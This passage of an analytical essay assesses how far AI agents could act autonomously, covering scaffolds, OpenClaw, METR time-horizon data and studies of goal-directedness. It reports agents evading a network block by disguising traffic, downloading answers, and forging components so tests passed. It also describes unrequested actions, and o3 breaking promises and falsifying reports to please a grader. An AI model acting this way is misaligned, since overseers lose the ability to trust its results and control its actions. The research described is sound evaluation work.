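Some researchers reach the opposite conclusion. In the experiments in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), changing the scaffold moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved them by only 2.5 to 5. But the paper's argument concerns frontier models of similar ability. The choice between such models can't matter much, so the scaffold determines which agent scores higher. This is useful to a company choosing a product now, but it is little evidence about the improvement since 2023, when the gap between models was enormous.

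Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied 18 models on a public leaderboard of agents. After they accounted for price and for which test each agent took, scaffolds explained more of the remaining differences in performance than models did. In some cases, switching scaffolds gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. However, accounting for price hides some of the model's contribution, since better models usually cost more. Most of the scaffolds also appeared on only one test, and the analysis compared them mainly with a single general-purpose scaffold, so the results depend on how good that scaffold was.

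The finding about cost is much more robust. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that three scaffolds differed by 0 to 8 points in success rate but by a factor of 40 in tokens per solved task. Liu and Han found a smaller effect, but one of their models still cost more than three times as much per solved task in Claude Code as in OpenCode. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions alone take up 16,600 tokens at every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. A poor scaffold can therefore make a capable agent too expensive to be worth running, but that is a much smaller obstacle than being unable to build the agent.

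Scaffolds may also matter more outside programming. On the office tasks in *OfficePrism* (2026), a model's scores with the best and worst of five scaffolds differed by a median of 8.6 points and by as much as 15.4. Part of this could be luck, since Liu and Han cite repeated runs of an unchanged coding agent that differed by up to 6 points. They also found differences of less than 2 points between scaffolds on a spreadsheet-editing test, although they tried only one model. Across a wider range of tests, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates that the spread between models is 5.2 times the spread between scaffolds.

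Bad software can make a good model perform poorly. Liu and Han describe a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the scaffold could reverse the ranking of models on the same test. But good scaffolds are free to download, so few people need to write their own.

### Weaker models need more help

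These results make more sense if a scaffold mainly makes up for what the model does badly. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three downloadable models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The scaffold changed the scores of the two stronger models by 0.9 and 1.7 points, and the score of the weakest, Inkling, by 7.5 points. The stronger models solved at least 95% of the tasks, which left little room for any scaffold to help. But *Harness-Bench* (2026), with ten models and seven scaffolds, also found that models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds on one measure of success (a correlation of −0.73). The pattern disappeared on a stricter measure that counted only perfect answers.

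Planning is one kind of help that a strong model no longer needs. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the experiments in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) showed that a planning component was "an accuracy scaffold for weaker models" and "a cost saver for stronger models".

Newer models can do much of the work that SWE-agent's careful interface once did, partly because developers trained them on tasks like these. The evidence therefore supports Bengio's claim only with a qualification. A hundred-line wrapper is enough for a 2026 model because the model's developer has already done the harder work of training it to use a command line and recover from errors. Such a wrapper was not enough for GPT-4 Turbo, even though that model could answer questions about programming very well.

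A developer could keep that advantage by training a model to work only in the company's own scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic gains from developing Claude and Claude Code together, and Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on runs from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another. But Claude Opus 5.5 lost only about 2 points when Liu and Han moved it out of Claude Code, a difference that was not statistically significant. For now, outsiders with access to the best models can use free software to get nearly all of the models' ability as coding agents.

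### OpenClaw, the AutoGPT of 2026

OpenClaw is the closest thing to a second attempt at AutoGPT with better models. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025, originally under the name Warelay. By 2 March 2026, about 247,000 people had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Steinberger had announced that he was joining OpenAI and leaving the project to a foundation.

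The program runs on the user's own computer and sends prompts to a model elsewhere. Most of its parts have a counterpart in AutoGPT.

| Part | AutoGPT in spring 2023 | OpenClaw in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Up to five goals, typed at the start | Requests in a messaging app such as Telegram or Signal |
| Model | OpenAI's models | The user's choice, including Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models |
| Tools | Web search, files, Python code, other GPT agents | The user's email, calendar and messaging accounts, among others |
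| Advice on how to act | General tips in the prompt | "Skills", which are folders of instructions for particular tasks |
| Long histories | A search for similar past steps | Compaction, which shortens the history as it grows |
| Default safeguards | The user approves each action | Broad permissions, with the sandbox for untrusted code switched off |

The skills resemble Voyager's library of Minecraft programs, except that people can write and share them. This is convenient but risky. Security researchers at Cisco found that a third-party skill they tested secretly sent the user's data elsewhere.

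Small businesses and freelancers have used OpenClaw to research potential customers, audit websites and update customer records. Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up an agent to explore its abilities and connect to websites for AI agents, such as the forum Moltbook. He later discovered that it had created a dating profile for him and was screening possible matches, though he had not explicitly asked it to.

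OpenClaw's popularity is weak evidence that it works better than its predecessor AutoGPT, which was also hugely popular before its users found out how often it got stuck. Controlled tests are more informative. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) collected long professional tasks from more than 250 experts in fields from finance to film editing. Scores ranged from 4.3% to 21.1% across twelve models running in OpenClaw, but only from 19.1% to 24.0% across five scaffolds running GPT-5.5. A group of twelve will tend to show a wider range than a group of five, so the true difference between the effects of models and scaffolds is probably smaller than these ranges suggest. But this is close to the experiment that Bengio's argument called for, and putting a better model into the same free wrapper did produce a much better agent, though it still scored below 25%.

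OpenClaw also has few unusual technical features. Sun and colleagues say it shares a basic design with Claude Code and Codex. All three have a main loop, a set of tools, a program that assembles the prompt, and ways to hand work to other agents and shorten long histories.

### What scaffolds still do

Managing the context window is still useful, especially when the window is small. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a model to about 20,000 tokens and compared two versions of a scaffold. One supplied the whole conversation in order. The other shortened old results as the window filled up and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The second version solved 72 of 169 tasks, compared with 43 for the first. With a larger window, the benefit is less clear. In one of Liu and Han's runs, mini-SWE-agent let the history overflow on 11 of 45 hard tasks, but the other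 scaffolds failed most of those 11 too.

Even a better model needs permissions, because they limit what the agent can do when it makes a bad choice. When Dan and colleagues left the internet open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-sharing sites in 32 of 642 runs, and in 25 of those it downloaded the project it was supposed to fix. They then blocked every connection except the one to the model. In one run, Google's Gemini disguised a request for outside code as traffic to the model, and the software blocked it.

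Scaffolds also check results. In the same experiments, agents that ran tests after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task, though this may be partly because runs that were going well were more likely to get that far. A model can choose to run such tests itself, but a check that the agent can't tamper with has to come from outside. For example, some agents that could not download a missing software component forged one. Their fixes passed when Dan and colleagues tested them on the agent's own machine but failed on a clean copy.

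Finally, scaffolds can run many agents at once. Claude Code lets the main agent start others to search through code or plan the next step. In METR's Triframe, before every action, one agent gives advice, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The software then carries out only the highest-rated one. In METR's preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better with Triframe than with the plain loop, but Claude Opus 4.5 did worse.

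Making many attempts in parallel helps more when a program can tell which one worked. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a system for programming contests that solved almost no problems on the first try, over 15% with a thousand tries, and over 30% with a million. Making a million tries depends more on computing power than on clever software, so a rich developer has a large advantage over a hobbyist in this part of scaffolding.

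## How much can agents do on their own by late 2026?

With a free scaffold of a hundred lines, a 2026 model can fix most of the bugs in SWE-bench. But those are fairly short jobs, and each comes with a test that shows whether the fix worked. The agents in Bengio's argument would have to manage long projects without a person to help when they get stuck, and usually without a test. So it matters a lot how long and untidy a job can get before current agents fail.

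### Difficulty in human hours

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which measures how difficult a task an agent can do by how long the task takes a skilled person. It is easy to misread as the length of time an agent can work unsupervised. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Looping over a ten-minute task all night doesn't give an agent a long time horizon.

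METR gets the human times by paying professionals, who average about five years' experience, to do the tasks with the same instructions as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. Kwa and colleagues, who introduced the measure in 2025, drew on more than 800 timed attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Their shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. Working out how one data format maps onto another and writing a conversion script takes 56 minutes. Writing custom graphics-chip code to speed up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

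An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

$$\log\left(\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t,$$

where $p(t)$ is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes. A more capable agent has a higher $\alpha$, and $\beta$ sets how much its odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At 50% success the left side is zero, and at 80% it is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, so

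$$t_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}, \qquad t_{80} = t_{50} \times 2^{-1.39/\beta}.$$

For example, an agent with $\alpha = 3.54$ and $\beta = 0.6$ has a 50% horizon of about 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes.

### How reliable is an agent inside its horizon?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested a simpler model in 2025. Suppose the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, however far into the task it is. This is the compounding-error formula with minutes in place of steps, and it gives the agent a half-life:

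$$p(t) = 0.5^{\,t/t_{50}}, \qquad t_{80} = t_{50} \times \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32 \, t_{50}.$$

An agent with a 60-minute horizon at 50% success should then have a horizon of about 19 minutes at 80%, and under a minute at 99%. But Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, not a third. GPT-5 has a similar gap. METR measured its horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong (tdo, 2025).

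The two models differ even more on long tasks. The table is for an agent with a 60-minute horizon, with $\beta = 0.6$ for METR's curve.

| Human time for the task | Constant failure rate | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 90% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 23% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 14% |

METR's curve is flatter, so the agent fails at some short tasks it would be expected to complete and completes some long ones it would be expected to fail. A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how well they suit the agent. METR found that on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures happened randomly at a constant rate, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results.

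How much retrying helps depends on whether an agent's failures are spread evenly across tasks or concentrated in some of them. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task, four attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time. If it instead always succeeds on a third of the tasks, never succeeds on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest, four attempts would solve only about 65% of the tasks. Retrying is still worthwhile, and someone with a harmful goal may need only one success. But more attempts won't necessarily get an agent past a step it can't do.

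The 80% horizons are less reliable than the 50% ones. METR's curve has only two parameters, so an improvement on hard tasks can lower the fitted 80% horizon even if the agent has not got worse at easy tasks (METR, 2026). A 2026 LessWrong post, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

### From four minutes to a working week

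METR has changed its tasks since 2025, so its older and newer figures aren't directly comparable. The original suite, Time Horizon 1.0, had 170 tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, from early 2026, has 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals for the newer suite.

| Model | Released | Suite 1.0 | Suite 1.1 | Range, suite 1.1 |
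|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 min | 4 min | 2 to 7 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1.2 to 3.4 h |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min | 2 to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2.8 to 12 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | not measured | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | not measured | 16 h or more | 8.5 to 55 h |

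METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% without any change to the model, mostly because METR changed the tasks. On the same task suite, the gain from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 six months later was a bit over threefold. The gain looks fivefold if Opus 4.6's 12 hours is compared with GPT-5's widely quoted earlier figure of 2 hours 17 minutes.

METR originally estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours. In March 2026 it found a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following noise too closely. Correcting the mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but had less effect on older models (METR, 2026). The table's figures for models up to Claude Opus 4.5 predate the correction, so the newest of them are probably somewhat too high.

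The measured growth rate of horizons also depends on the suite. Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. For models released since 2023, METR calculated a doubling time of 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one. For models released since 2024, it was 109 days on the old suite and 89 days on the new one.

On 20 November 2026 METR published a large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in suite 1.1. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that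 the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, but it isn't clear that growth has sped up. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between METR's two earlier estimates for the new suite, and the tasks have changed again. The update does show that the trend continued through a year in which METR's old suite could no longer measure it.

AutoGPT's users in 2023 had a model with a four-minute horizon, and a week of human work is about 600 times as long. For checkable software work, agents have since largely gained the ability to complete long tasks, and sooner than people close to the measurements expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January, before the Opus 4.6 result, that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, well short of a 40-hour working week.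 By March Cotra, who now works at METR, called this much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours.

### Thin data at the long end

The ranges in the table get very wide for the best models because METR had few tasks hard enough for them to fail. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in suite 1.1 that were estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. When an agent can do most of the hardest tasks, a few lucky or unlucky runs have a big effect on where the curve crosses 50%. On the day it added Claude Mythos Preview, METR marked all measurements above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable.

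The human times are also less reliable for long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26. Across the whole suite, Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of task lengths were expert estimates rather than measurements. If experts consistently guess too high for long tasks, agents will appear to have longer horizons than they do.

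An agent can also sometimes succeed without earning it, by finding a loophole in the scoring program or getting hold of the answer. Claude Opus 5, for example, downloaded the finished version of a project it was supposed to fix. METR searches its runs for such cases with language models, keywords and human readers, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score. This check is sensible, but it relies on people noticing, and a missed case matters most among the long tasks because there are few of them.

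None of this much weakens the finding that horizons have grown exponentially. In a LessWrong discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, one commenter objected that a range of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 was too wide for reliable conclusions. Another replied that the exponential trend appears with many of the different curves that fit the relation between task length and success. If the human times were all wrong by the same factor, the doubling time would not change either.

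Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis suggests that some of the early growth in time horizons was easier than it looked. Using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they estimated how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, instead of assuming that each doubling in time adds the same amount of difficulty. Their curve predicted held-out results better than METR's method. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. So going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

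The time horizon doubled about seven and a half times between GPT-4 (4 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours), and roughly three of those doublings fall in that flat stretch. Progress beyond the first agents' range was therefore smaller than METR's plot implies. But most of the growth from 2025 onwards, when agents became useful, lies on the steep part. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth is exponential.

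Predicting where the trend goes is much riskier. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable statistical models to the suite 1.1 data. All four fit about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ greatly.

Developers may also be training their models for the benchmarks. A critic writing for the news site Transformer rejects the defence that many other benchmarks show the same pattern, arguing that those benchmarks share METR's problems with guessed times and unrealistic tasks, and that the leading companies are "aggressively fine-tuning for all of them". If so, the scores would be a bad guide to work that the companies had not trained for. This would matter less for the narrower point that companies can train agents to do long tasks at all.

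Cotra also questions whether a long task is really one task or a collection of shorter ones. Someone who spends an hour debugging a failing test has to keep the whole problem in mind, and splitting the work among ten people would only slow it down. But people can write a plan for a month-long project and divide the pieces among colleagues, and a job of several years nearly always consists of shorter jobs. If agents can reliably do pieces that take 80 hours, one agent might assign the pieces to others, and the group might make progress on a project of any size.

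Cotra doubts that dividing long projects into short tasks for agents will fully work. Most projects need people who understand the bigger picture, and dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs that understanding might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and can keep doing tedious work, so they can write far more documentation than a human team would. Some very precisely specified projects already suit them. By March 2026 agents had produced a web browser and a C compiler, and had ported a large game. Cotra says these jobs would have taken a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured time horizons suggested.

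### Work that nothing can check automatically

METR's original tasks all have clear instructions and a program that scores the result. To find out how much this made agents look more capable, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working or whether resources are limited. Among tasks of similar length, agents did worse on the messier ones. However, they were improving at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks, with no sign that progress on the messier ones had stalled.

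The November update also covers tasks whose answers no program can score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

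These tasks resemble the daily work of METR's own staff, so the judges knew what a useful design looks like. The tasks are also hard, and many competent programmers couldn't design a useful AI evaluation. But the models can do a week's worth of programming, which is also beyond most people. Sayash Kapoor, who led the 2024 tests in which simple baselines matched elaborate agents, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

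METR (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. It judged the model substantially better than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. METR based the first judgment mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and on information from Anthropic. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary.

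The results are similar for ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave six models real tasks from its work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the top scores on Epoch's capabilities index. Epoch is only one employer, with its own kind of work, and an agent that narrowly misses the standard could still save an employee most of the time a task takes. Even so, a model can lead the benchmarks without being able to take over a job.

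We would expect this gap, because reinforcement learning depends on a reliable way to check results. An agent can now spend the equivalent of a week carrying out a plan, but it is much worse at judging whether the plan was worth carrying out. This matters little for a goal like breaking into a computer system, where the agent can tell whether it got in. It would be a serious handicap for an agent that had to run a company or build political influence over several years, because feedback on those goals is slow and ambiguous.

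### Inside OpenAI and Google

The most direct evidence about real work comes from the companies that build the agents, because their researchers use them every day. OpenAI published data on this use in a blog post on 18 November 2026, and Google included some in the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon.

Naam (2026), a technology writer, uses evidence from OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to attack forecasts based on time horizons. Naam compares the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside each company with the length that benchmark trends imply for the same models. The implied horizon is 33 times the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. The horizons implied by *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecast a rapid takeoff in AI capabilities, are 111 and 114 times the internal ones. Naam also puts the trend's 80% horizon for the best model on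 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

That is startlingly different from a working week, but a good part of the difference comes from comparing different things. The 26.7 hours was converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and has no unit of time, using the past relation between the index and METR's time horizons. METR did not measure it directly. If 80% horizons are about five times shorter than 50% ones, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of over 130 hours, or more than three working weeks. METR's own update reportedly found a 50% horizon of about one working week. So some of Naam's gap is between METR's measurements and other people's extrapolations from them.

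Naam answers critics in an addendum. Their objections include that the index may not be the ideal measure and that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could explain why the best model beats the internal data, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's agents with the benchmark estimate for matching models.

The third objection, that some of the real tasks are impossible, is stronger than it sounds. METR confirms that a person can do each of its tasks, but nobody checks this for the requests researchers give an agent at work. Some of those requests will be based on a mistake or need a file that doesn't exist. Suppose the agent from before, with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, is given requests like these, and some fraction of them is impossible at every length.

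| Impossible requests | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 min | 12 min |
| 10% | 46 min | 5 min |
| 15% | 40 min | 2.4 min |
| 20% | 33 min | 0 |

The agent is equally capable in every row. With 15% impossible requests, its 80% horizon falls by a factor of five, and with 20% it can't reach 80% success on tasks of any length. The 50% horizon falls much less. Because Naam chose the 80% horizon, the comparison is very sensitive to how many impossible requests the data contain.

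Task length also depends on who is timed. METR's times come from people who, like the agent, are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 12 minutes could therefore take one to three and a half hours on METR's scale. Combined with 15% impossible requests, this difference would produce a gap of 25 to 90 times, a range that includes Naam's 33 and 41. These may not be the actual causes, but they could produce a gap that large even if METR measured its own tasks perfectly.

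Naam is nonetheless right that the internal figure is the better guide for a company deciding how many researchers it still needs. An agent would have to replace experienced employees, who face the bad requests too. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do a day of a professional's normal work, and says its agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running a test.

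Naam's point about growth is harder to answer. OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted. A constant share of impossible requests, or a constant difference between insiders and contractors, would lower the horizon without slowing its growth, so neither explains the slowdown. The mix of tasks may have changed, because people give agents harder work as they come to trust them, and four months is a short period. But if the internal horizon keeps growing slowly for another year while benchmark horizons keep doubling every few months, then the benchmarks are measuring something that matters less and less for real research.

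Google's data also give a more direct measure of autonomy. In October 2026 Decrypt reported, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. That is far from an AI company running itself, though the figure reflects how Google chooses to work as well as what its agents can do. An engineer may step in to save time or because the rules require it.

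Agents can speed up research a great deal without being able to do it alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the increase was probably due to AI. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

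If the estimate is right, a group of capable people who make the judgment calls and have agents carry out the work can already get about twice as much done. People with harmful goals could work the same way, without waiting for agents that need no help.

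## Do these agents pursue goals, or only carry out instructions?

A time horizon shows how long a task can get before an agent usually fails, but not why it fails. Suppose two agents have to find the cheapest of five couriers for a parcel, and both name the wrong one. The first compared all five but misread a price table, and it makes the same mistake when someone asks it only to read the table. The second can read the tables but stopped after checking two couriers. Both get the same score, but only the second failed for lack of goal-directedness, because the first used all the ability it had.

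The two failures have different remedies, which matters for Bengio's claim. A smarter model would probably read the table correctly, but it might still stop after two couriers. If models often stop early like this, typing a goal into a wrapper achieves less than it seems to.

### Comparing what a model does with what it can do

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found a way to tell these failures apart. They tested a model on each part of a task separately, used the results to simulate how well it would do on the whole task if it used those skills fully, and compared the simulation with what the model actually did. Their measure of goal-directedness is

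$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}},$$

where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average score, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the average score from acting at random, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the average score in the simulation. A model that uses all its skills gets 1, even if those skills are poor.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure each one as often as it likes, but every reading has a typical error of 10%. The simulation takes the true heights, adds errors like those the model made when its only task was to measure a block, and picks the two blocks that then look tallest.

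With four blocks, a random pair makes a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best pair makes one of 17 cm. Suppose two models both average 16.2 cm. If the first model measures blocks only well enough to average 16.2 cm, its goal-directedness is 1. If the second measures well enough to average 16.8 cm, its goal-directedness is $(16.2 - 15)/(16.8 - 15) \approx 0.67$.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, running each task 30 times with each number of blocks. Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

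The usual failing was taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro had to build two towers of roughly equal height from five blocks. It measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without taking more. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, so they were certainly too high. A 7 cm block looks taller than an 8 cm block about 17% of the time with one reading of each, but only about 0.2% of the time when nine readings of each are averaged.

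In a harder task, the model had to plan two towers and then build them. Here too, a model could have the ability to reach a goal without fully using it. The software replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and added irrelevant Wikipedia excerpts to a fifth of its replies. GPT-4o had been nearly perfect at building a given arrangement when that was its only job, but it did no better than the other models on the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes, but it used nearly all of its ability.

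The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across the four main tasks, so goal-directedness seems to be a fairly stable property of a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that the answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement left most of the gap in place. Users could set the goal in the prompt but had much less control over how hard the model worked toward it.

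These results come from toy tasks and old models. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, but these often made up the environment's replies, so they were difficult to test systematically. Low scores are ambiguous too. Developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish quickly, and a model that takes one measurement and moves on could be pursuing that goal quite effectively.

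### Losing the goal on a long run

The block tasks rarely took more than about a hundred steps. Over longer runs, an agent can also gradually stop pursuing its goal, which researchers call goal drift. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in their instructions and then exposed them to competing goals. In some runs, the agent had to pursue a different goal for a while as a means to the original one, and the researchers tested whether it would switch back.

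All the agents drifted to some degree. The best one, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Arike and colleagues found evidence that drift came partly from pattern-matching, which grew stronger as the history got longer. After hundreds of actions that serve another goal, one more such action is the natural continuation, even though the original goal is still in the prompt. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up that used the same code, concludes that pressure from the context can still undermine an agent's goals.

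*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether agents stay coherent over much longer periods. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee, and a run can exceed 20 million tokens. Each step is simple, so the difficulty of individual steps is unlikely to explain poor results over a long run.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with $500 and ended with an average net worth of about $2,200, but its worst run ended at $476. Every model had some runs that failed. In one run, Claude wrongly assumed that an order had arrived, failed to restock the machine, and decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charges to the FBI as a crime. The failures did not cluster around the point where the context window filled up, so limited memory was probably not the main cause.

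The root of the problem in this run was a false belief about a delivery, so the run doesn't prove that the agent had lost its goal. Reporting unauthorised charges is reasonable if the business really has closed. Vending-Bench mostly measures how much money is left at the end, which doesn't distinguish an agent that has abandoned its goal from one pursuing it on false information. *AutoVend* (2026), a paper on a newer test in which agents run vending operations across several sites, makes the same criticism of final scores. It also describes how the tests have grown. Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year, and in other tests agents run online shops or a supermarket.

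Drift has clearly become less of an obstacle since then, at least in programming. An agent could not finish a task that takes a person a week if it regularly forgot what the task was. But a programming agent can stay on track by running tests to see what is still broken, whereas running a vending machine provides much vaguer feedback.

### Goals in the prompt and goals in the weights

So far, the goal has been a sentence in the prompt. Anyone who controls the prompt can replace it, as the creator of ChaosGPT did. But training can also leave tendencies in the model's weights that persist whatever the prompt contains.

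Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give an example of the two in conflict. A user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number, but other text in the prompt showed that an automatic grader would reward an even one. The model disregarded the request in order to satisfy the grader. The transcript is hand-picked, but it shows what the team at Apollo Research and OpenAI was looking for. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. ("Belief" here means information in the model that affects what it does.)

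Reward-seeking is hard to detect because graders usually reward what developers want, so a model seeking reward acts just like one trying to do what developers want. Testing the model with a prompt where the grader rewards something the developer doesn't want doesn't fully solve this, since a capable model may recognise the test. According to OpenAI, such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

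Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through training. They wrote thousands of fake memos, news articles and academic papers for each experiment. One copy of the model trained on documents in which graders prefer single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones, and another trained on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies then lean toward the grader's style, the model is siding with the grader over the user.

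The team did this with four versions of o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Testing three style choices and six pairs of authorities required 36 separately trained copies of each version. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The results changed much less for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against European law, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to whatever they read about authorities.

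The team then ran a more serious test than the one with quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

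In both cases, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late version had broken the promise about as often before reading any of the documents, so they did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. A developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that the model valued keeping its word, but it would stop keeping its word if it expected a different reward. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

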